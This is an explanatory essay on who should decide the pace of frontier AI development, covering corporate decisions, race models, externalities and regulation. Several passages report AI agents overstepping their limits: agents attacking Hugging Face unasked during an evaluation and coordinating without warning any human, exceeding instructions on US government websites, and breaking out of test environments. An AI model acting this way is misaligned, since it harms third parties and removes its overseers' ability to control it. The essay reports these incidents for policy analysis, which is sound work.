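# Who should decide the pace of AI development: companies, scientists, ethics committees or the public

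## What does it mean to set the pace of AI, and who sets it now?

"Frontier AI" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As of the end of 2026, these companies make most of the decisions about how fast the technology advances, under commercial pressure and with few binding limits. This arrangement is now disputed. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown, and US President Donald Trump refused to impose one. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, the difficulty is that the companies know most about their systems but have a commercial interest in how governments regulate them, while governments can demand accountability but also want their own country to lead.

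The pace of AI covers both how fast capabilities improve and how soon companies put new models to use. One can slow without the other. The Chinese business reporter 刘 (Liu, 2026) noted in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that when OpenAI suspended its largest planned training run in August 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon, because the suspension would delay only later ones.

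Capability growth also has more than one source. Companies first put a model through pretraining, the largest stage, in which it learns to predict text and other data. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at prediction after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a cap on pretraining alone would still leave room for capabilities to grow. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic expects companies under such a cap to try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own problems of alignment (making models pursue what people intend), and to use the waiting time to find better training methods.

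### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If each generation is better at research than the last, AI could improve faster than people can check it. No company has achieved this, but AI already does a good deal of the work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and the median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for them. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by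 March 2028 but concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, much of it written by the company's model Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

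It is harder to establish whether all this help makes the models themselves improve faster. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks. The team reviewed internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The twofold estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies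 are included.

OpenAI's own data show a sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster.

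Both findings have rival explanations. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the OpenAI curve rose because the company failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The commenter treats this as the default explanation, without claiming that it is true. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar case about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's models made the same jump only in late 2025, so METR may have measured a one-time change that reached Anthropic later than OpenAI.

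Earlier work gives the sceptics some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April, reports a clear acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The acceleration began when reasoning models arrived and is concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Broad capability indices also do not show the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss data. To explain this gap, METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the hypothesis.

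Progress in programming and mathematics has sped up, but how much AI research assistance contributes to this remains uncertain. The cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size in deciding who should set the pace. If the cause is a backlog, the pace will settle once it clears, whereas a feedback loop would keep shortening the time in which anyone could intervene. Better data may not resolve the uncertainty soon, because the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports.

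The other reason for urgency is that models entered real outside systems. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that the agents had coordinated over several days. METR's data cover 1,206 agents with some involvement, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn a human.

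The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. 刘 recounts that Anthropic also disclosed three intrusions during its own tests in July, and that in early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, although the agencies found no leak of nonpublic information, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

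Heath (2026) points out in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. A regulator who inspected models only at release would have been too late.

### Five decisions, and who makes them

A company sets its pace by deciding what to research, when to start a large training run, when to use a new model internally, when to release it, and when to halt or withdraw it. Outsiders have more influence over some of these decisions than others.

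Company leaders choose what to research. OpenAI stresses that people, not its agents, still set the priorities. Investors influence research by choosing what to fund. Two young companies pursuing self-improving AI, Inherent and Recursive Superintelligence, have raised $50 million and $650 million respectively, according to 杨 (Yang) in *AI面临失控？*. Almost nothing can overrule these choices. Employees can object or leave, as Jacob Coxon did in September; he is one of more than a thousand researchers who have spoken out, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay*.

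Company managers also decide whether large training runs go ahead. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI set the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the response itself. European law offers little check at this stage because the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, drawing on a New York Times investigation. Pachocki has proposed that companies bind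 themselves to common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Internal use is the least visible of the five. A company can use a new model to help develop its successor before customers know the model exists, and the European exemption for research seems to cover much of this use too. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access similar to an employee's. Amodei says their role is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the models. This lets outsiders observe Anthropic's decisions about internal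 use, but Anthropic still makes them.

Governments have the most leverage when a model is released, since a product on the market falls under existing law. Even then, companies act before governments do. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability, and Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public for similar reasons. US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill in April to require safety tests, but it had not advanced by late September.

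The power to halt matters most when something has already gone wrong. OpenAI used it in the summer and again in September, when it stopped training its latest models within hours of disclosing the incidents on government websites. Condon reports that the company will resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders have no good way to check that confidence. Some of the commenters whom 刘 cites suspected that a company could stop a disappointing training run and call it a safety pause, which outsiders would struggle to distinguish from a real one. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a law requiring a kill switch but could not find enough support for it. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

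### Who else could decide

Company leaders and owners make most of these decisions today. Scientists could make more of them, either by refusing certain work as employees or by agreeing on limits as a profession. Ethics committees, which usually draw members from several disciplines, review research or products and may have the power to reject them. Citizens could decide by voting or through assemblies chosen by lot. Legislators can write binding rules, and regulators can apply them.

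These groups overlap. Pachocki is both a scientist and an executive of a company with investors to satisfy. The groups can also share a decision. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wants the safety frameworks that companies now follow voluntarily to become mandatory and to be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. Companies would still contribute most of the technical content, but they could no longer ignore it. Decisions could also be divided by type. For example, a legislature might limit large training runs but not the choice of research topics.

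### Five tests for a decision-maker

Anyone who sets the pace of AI needs to understand the systems well enough, or be able to find out enough, to judge the risks of going faster or slower. METR's team saw more of Anthropic than almost any outsider, yet it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A legislator who reads the published assessment must therefore take much of it on trust.

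Incentives are what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose from each possible answer. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. Anthropic's case rested partly on a small staff survey, in which it had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A company can make such a mistake in good faith, but it has less reason to look for flaws in a reassuring result when it benefits from that result.

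Legitimacy gives the people affected by a decision a reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. Trump's refusal to slow AI down has some legitimacy, whatever its merits, because American voters elected him and can punish his party, whereas nobody outside OpenAI elected Altman. But neither man answers to the people in other countries who will live with the results.

Speed of response is how long a decision-maker needs to act on new evidence. OpenAI stopped training within hours in September. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, well before ChatGPT existed, but the Act's scientific panel on frontier models had no members until June 2026.

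The last power is enforcement, which means making others comply when they would prefer not to. OpenAI can stop its own training runs but not Anthropic's. In *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads Pachocki as accepting that OpenAI will hold back by itself when it must but cannot slow the field alone. The European Commission has legal powers over companies that sell in Europe, and an AI safety unit of about 40 people to exercise them.

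## How do profit and competition affect the speed companies choose?

A company that delays a model loses sales and may lose its place among the leaders, while most of the people it protects by waiting are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Economics and game theory give several reasons why such a company might move faster than is good for society, and the remedy depends on which reason applies.

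### Harm the company does not pay for

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than those who make it. Suppose a firm can release a model now or wait until it has fixed a dangerous fault. Releasing early earns the firm an extra $1 billion but has a 0.05% chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm to society as a whole is 0.05% of $10 trillion, or $5 billion, which is five times the extra earnings.

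The firm's own calculation is different because its shareholders have limited liability. They can lose only what they invested, and a bankrupt company cannot pay the remaining damages. If the firm is worth $1 trillion, the accident can cost it at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. That is less than the $1 billion it would gain, so the firm releases the model. It may do so even if everyone at the firm agrees on the size of the risk.

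With these figures, society would want the firm to wait whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 0.1 in 1,000 (0.01%), but the firm waits only when it exceeds 0.1%. Stricter liability law cannot close the gap, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has. Smaller firms have even less to lose. A firm worth $5 billion would have an expected loss of only $2.5 million.

Insurance could close the gap in principle. An insurer that covered the full $10 trillion would have to charge at least $5 billion, and at that price the firm would wait. But such cover may not exist. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public, that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The law requires a prospectus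 to tell investors what they could lose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for AI.

The example assumes that the chance of an accident is 0.05%, but nobody knows whether the true figure is that or a hundred times more or less, and a firm that profits from release has a reason to settle on a low estimate. The example's financial calculation also leaves out a reason for caution, which is that the worst accidents would harm the executives and their families too.

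### The race between companies

The firm in the example has no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

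A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus a number called enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public, the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.1. Winning that way is worth about *s* − 0.1 to the second team, while staying behind is worth 0.5*s*, so it stays behind only if *s* is 0.2 or less. To keep its lead, the leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a smaller lead tends to take more risk.

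The table gives the average risk of disaster in equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Maximum capability is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams usually mean more danger because each has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by taking risks. But at very low enmity, when teams know only their own capability, a third team slightly lowers the risk, since the best of three is usually more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions. Enmity increases the risk more reliably. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lifts the risk for two uninformed teams from zero to 50%. Halving the maximum capability, which makes skill matter less relative to cutting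 corners, has the same effect.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising result is that information tends to increase the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a clear reason to take risks, while a team that knows nothing about its position hedges. Ignorance is the safest of the three states in the table, and which of the other two is worse depends on the numbers chosen.

The model assumes a single finish line and a winner who takes everything. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the teams cannot bargain, watch each other or face a regulator. Most of these assumptions do not fit frontier companies, which release models every few months, overtake one another and can learn from small accidents before a large one. The model would fit better if recursive self-improvement gave the first company to reach it a lead that nobody could close. Its percentages are not forecasts,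 so it is best used to identify which conditions make a race more dangerous.

### Whether rivals can trust each other

Many executives say they would slow down if their competitors did. Whether that is enough to slow development depends on whether a company would still race if it were certain that its competitors had slowed, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the firm's payoff and the second is its rival's.

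| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival slows down, a firm gains 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, the firm gains 1 by racing and nothing by slowing down. The firm therefore races whatever it expects its rival to do, and so does the rival, although both would be better off if they slowed down together.

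In a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here the firm prefers to match its rival, whether the rival slows or races. If *p* is the probability it gives to the rival slowing, then slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is the better choice only when *p* exceeds two-thirds. If there are several rivals who decide independently, and the slowdown fails if any one of them defects, the firm needs more confidence in each. With four rivals, it must be about 90% sure of every one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that five AI developers signed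 a White House accord on safety in September. Each of them has four rivals within that group, so four is a realistic number.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that the AI race is a stag hunt, both between companies and between the United States and China. They believe each participant would gain more from a shared slowdown than from a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. If they are right, nobody has to be forced to slow down. Companies need only verification that the others are slowing and a witness all sides trust, a role for which Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly.

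Some public statements by AI companies and their leaders fit a stag hunt. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman agreed within hours and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". In June, Anthropic had written that it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same things, because they too do better when they all slow down, and would then break the agreement after signing it.

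The externality example gives a reason to doubt this. The firm earns $0.5 billion more by releasing early than by waiting, even if every rival waits, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. This becomes a stag hunt only if the firm's executives care about harm that the company would never pay for. Some executives may care. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, and someone who believes that has strong personal reasons to prefer a shared slowdown. But a company that has fallen behind may prefer to catch up while the leading companies wait.

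The payoffs can also change as the technology does. If the payoff for racing alone in the stag hunt were 3.5 instead of 3, a firm would need to be 80% sure that its rival would hold back, and at 4 no degree of confidence would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes the company's claim that without it, Anthropic will lose to its rivals. The more valuable recursive self-improvement becomes, the closer the race comes to a prisoner's dilemma.

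Landemore and Tang's claim is therefore plausible for leaders who fear a catastrophe and expect to gain little from a short lead, but they have not shown that it holds for the whole industry. If they are wrong, verification will still help by exposing cheating, but companies that cheat will also need to be penalized. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any fine worth more than one point would make slowing the better choice.

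Verification also has to cover the right facts. In a stag hunt, where each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, evidence that a rival is keeping its promise makes slowing safer, but evidence of how capable the rival's models are can intensify a race. Evaluators inside a company see both kinds of evidence. Anthropic faced this problem when it redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, and the redactions also left rivals with less evidence to rely on.

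### How OpenAI and Anthropic have behaved

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. According to a Chinese summary of the article, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises that it must improve faster.

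The reporters saw the emails, so the exchange is well supported. OpenAI's own technical report in August also revealed that the company had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). The emails don't show where the deadline came from. Joshua Saxe, a security executive whom 杨 quotes, thinks OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure, but he was judging from outside. Even a company without rivals could prioritize a release date over a warning because it wants the revenue. Reporters are also less likely to hear about warnings that executives heeded.

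Anthropic's stock market listing shows the financial pressure more fully. The company filed its prospectus on October 26 and began trading on November 19, after selling 980 million shares at $83 each to raise about $81 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The prospectus's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends on having the best models and that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures, as Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

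Anthropic's contracts make delay expensive. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Some commitments require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their spending quickly. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could trigger defaults on other agreements and lose access to computing. Every month without a competitive model would therefore leave it with large bills and uncertain revenue. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards model the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch, to find out whether using a safeguard would set off a financial crisis.

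Anthropic could probably survive a quarter's delay, at least for now. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand before its listing, and its operations and investments brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Its commitments are also spread over years. The pressure to avoid a delay comes more from what it would do to the company's competitive position. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, when it grew 45%, partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' models.

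The filing also lists the risk that a serious accident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful. But its rivals would also bear part of the harm from Anthropic's own mistakes, which is another externality. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a further risk, that the company's views on safety could provoke "political backlash".

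OpenAI instead put off its listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on September 11 that, given events in AI safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He explained that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Taken at face value, his explanation confirms that public shareholders would make caution harder.

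The timing weakens the case that safety caused the delay. In June, OpenAI was already reported to be leaning towards a 2027 listing. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that one reason was that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In August, the finance chief told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. OpenAI still needed investors despite the delay. In September, it was seeking at least $30 billion privately. It later cut its target to no more than $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). Altman may have meant what he said, but safety and commercial reasons both favoured a delay, so it is impossible to tell from the decision which of them mattered.

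### Rewards for caution

Competition can also push companies towards safety, which Amodei has long called a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this works in recruitment. When a researcher chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

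In the games above, a reward for caution raises the payoff from slowing. In the stag hunt, a bonus of half a point would cut how confident a firm needs to be that its rival will slow too, from 67% to 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of more than one point would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did. The mechanism is sound, but the size of the bonus is an open question.

Recruiting seems to give companies a real incentive to take safety seriously. Skilled researchers are scarce, and many of them care about safety. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned that September. According to the website The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors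 were moving. His case supports Amodei's account of why people join, but the reputation that attracted him did not determine how fast the company moved.

The evidence that customers reward safety is less encouraging. Anthropic courts businesses by emphasising safety, and it has done well with them. But OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, when the Hugging Face attack became public. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that growth then stopped, and that insiders mostly blamed the disappointing debut of a new model, GPT-6.2. If they are right, customers punished a weak product faster than a security failure, although OpenAI might have grown even more without the attack.

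Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, so its warnings and its legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose did not drive investors away. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had raised the possibility that this duty would lead some investors to discount the stock. The gain does not show that investors paid more for the shares because of the company's caution, since Anthropic was also a better business than OpenAI. Landymore reports that OpenAI's operating losses in the last quarter, at $13.5 billion, exceeded all of Anthropic's since its founding.

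Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also concedes that his strategy of setting an example works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that stays ahead to set an example therefore adds to the competitive pressure it hopes to reduce.

### How to tell which force is stronger

Amodei's account and the race model both predict that companies will copy safety measures that are visible and take little time or money. Within hours, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which looks like a race to the top, but admitting evaluators does not by itself delay a release. A better test would be whether companies copy measures that add weeks to development. If one company lengthened its testing and others did the same without a law requiring it, that would be considerable support for Amodei's account.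 If the others used the time to overtake it, the race model would gain similar support.

Testing records would help too. Companies know how long they tested each model, which warnings staff raised and how managers responded. If competition drives haste, companies would test for less time and executives would override more warnings when a rival was about to release something. If haste comes mainly from the externality, a company would cut corners about as often when it was well ahead. Embedded evaluators could collect these figures from several companies without publishing anything about the models.

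A comparison of two models of similar ability and price from companies with different safety records would better show whether customers and investors value caution than Anthropic's success against OpenAI, because those two companies also differ in products, costs and management. A change in one company's sales, borrowing costs or job applications after it disclosed an incident would also be better evidence. Amodei's evidence so far consists mostly of his own experience of recruiting. He says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Figures for those sacrifices, compared with what the company gained in staff and customers, would show how much caution the market rewards.

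## What is the case for leaving the pace to companies and markets?

Advocates of leaving the pace to companies accept that firms pursue profit. They argue that firms will still choose a better pace than an authority that must approve each step, provided the firms compete for customers and pay for the harm they cause. They add that an overcautious authority also causes deaths and lost income, although these losses are harder to see.

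### Who knows enough to decide

An AI company sees its model's test results and failures months before anyone else. A regulator would have to learn most of this from the company, which might be training its next model by the time the regulator had written a rule.

Advocates also draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts an economy depends on are dispersed among millions of people, each of whom knows their own circumstances. In his example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users everywhere economise without needing to know why. A central planner would first have to collect all their knowledge, much of which is never reported. In the same way, a hospital and a games studio each know how serious a model's mistakes would be for them, and can adopt AI at different speeds.

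In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society should deal with other problems as they arise. Many firms will then try many ideas, including some that an authority would have rejected.

Greg Beato, co-author of a book on the benefits of AI, makes this case for chatbots in a podcast by the science magazine Undark. He says that people often discover the real risks of a technology only after some deployment, and compares AI to the car, whose makers built engines and wheels before anyone added stoplights and guardrails. He concludes that regulation should respond to risks and never pre-empt them. He also treats people's choice to use a product as a form of consent. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said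 in Paris in June 2025 that anyone who wants AI to be developed safely should "do it in the open". Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies competing to develop AI, so it gains from a fast pace regardless of which company leads.

Hayek's argument supports leaving adoption to users more than it supports leaving training runs to a few companies. Knowledge of frontier models is concentrated in those companies, and no market price reflects the chance of a catastrophe. Knowledge inside a company also doesn't always influence its decisions, as the unheeded warnings from OpenAI's employees showed. Beato makes his case conditional on competition. He counted about a dozen large developers and said that a market with only three would be "more of an issue".

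Learning from mistakes also requires that people can survive and correct them. Adam Becker, a journalist and astrophysicist who debated Beato, pointed to social media, which spread widely before governments understood its effects. He blames it for much of today's crisis of democracy. Beato thinks its record is mixed, since it also helped movements such as #MeToo grow. But even on his view, the public learned of its effects only after billions of people depended on it.

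Thierer's rule has an exception for serious harm, and much of the dispute over frontier AI is about whether that exception applies. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity would easily qualify if it were well founded. Those who reject such estimates would say nobody has yet made the compelling case Thierer requires.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability can influence pace without anyone setting a release date. A company that expects to pay $100 million for releasing a faulty product will spend up to that amount, including the cost of delay, to fix it first. Reputation has a similar effect because customers can leave.

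David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House AI czar until March 2026, wants to rely on these pressures. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September, he told them that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was to "agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he objected to two things they wanted in return. They asked for a waiver of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and he said this was "so you can form a cartel". They also asked for an approval process that would take precedence over product liability.

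His suspicion has a sound basis in economics. Established companies can gain from costly rules that keep smaller rivals out, and official approval may protect them when a product later does harm. Altman himself told Congress in 2025 that a system of prior approval would be "disastrous" for the American AI industry.

Sacks goes further, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that "this is becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". Even if he were right about the resignation, the attack on Hugging Face happened, and a company that asks for a rule that benefits it can still be right about the danger.

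Sacks advises companies to slow down voluntarily but offers no way to punish one that breaks the agreement. His advice could therefore work if each company prefers to slow down as long as the others do (a stag hunt), but not if each gains by speeding ahead whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma).

Liability works best when the harm is limited and easy to trace, as when a faulty program deletes a customer's records. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will extend strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person will not need to prove that the maker was careless. They will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the damage, which could be hard after an attack involving several models and companies. Limited liability also makes this protection weakest for the largest accidents, where the damages may exceed what the company can pay.

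### What drug approval reveals about delay

The best-studied example of harm caused by delay comes from medicine. Until 1962, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency did not object within a fixed period. Amendments passed that year also required evidence that the drug worked, and ended automatic approval.

The economist Sam Peltzman measured the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to predict how many drugs with new active ingredients would have appeared without the amendments, and found that the actual number was less than half of that. He estimated the missing drugs' value to patients from the prices and sales of new drugs. He also checked whether the law had kept useless drugs off the market. If it had, doctors and patients should have abandoned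 fewer of the new drugs after trying them, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

Later work weakened two of these steps. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. American regulation still appeared to have made new drugs much more expensive to develop, but it explained only part of the decline.

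The other weakness is Peltzman's assumption that doctors and patients would learn which drugs worked and stop buying the rest. After 1962, the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety grounds alone. By 1984 it had reached a final decision on most of the 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them ineffective. Patients often recover without treatment, so neither they nor their doctors can easily tell from experience whether a drug helped. Companies that buy AI may find it just as hard to judge from months of trouble-free use how safe a model is.

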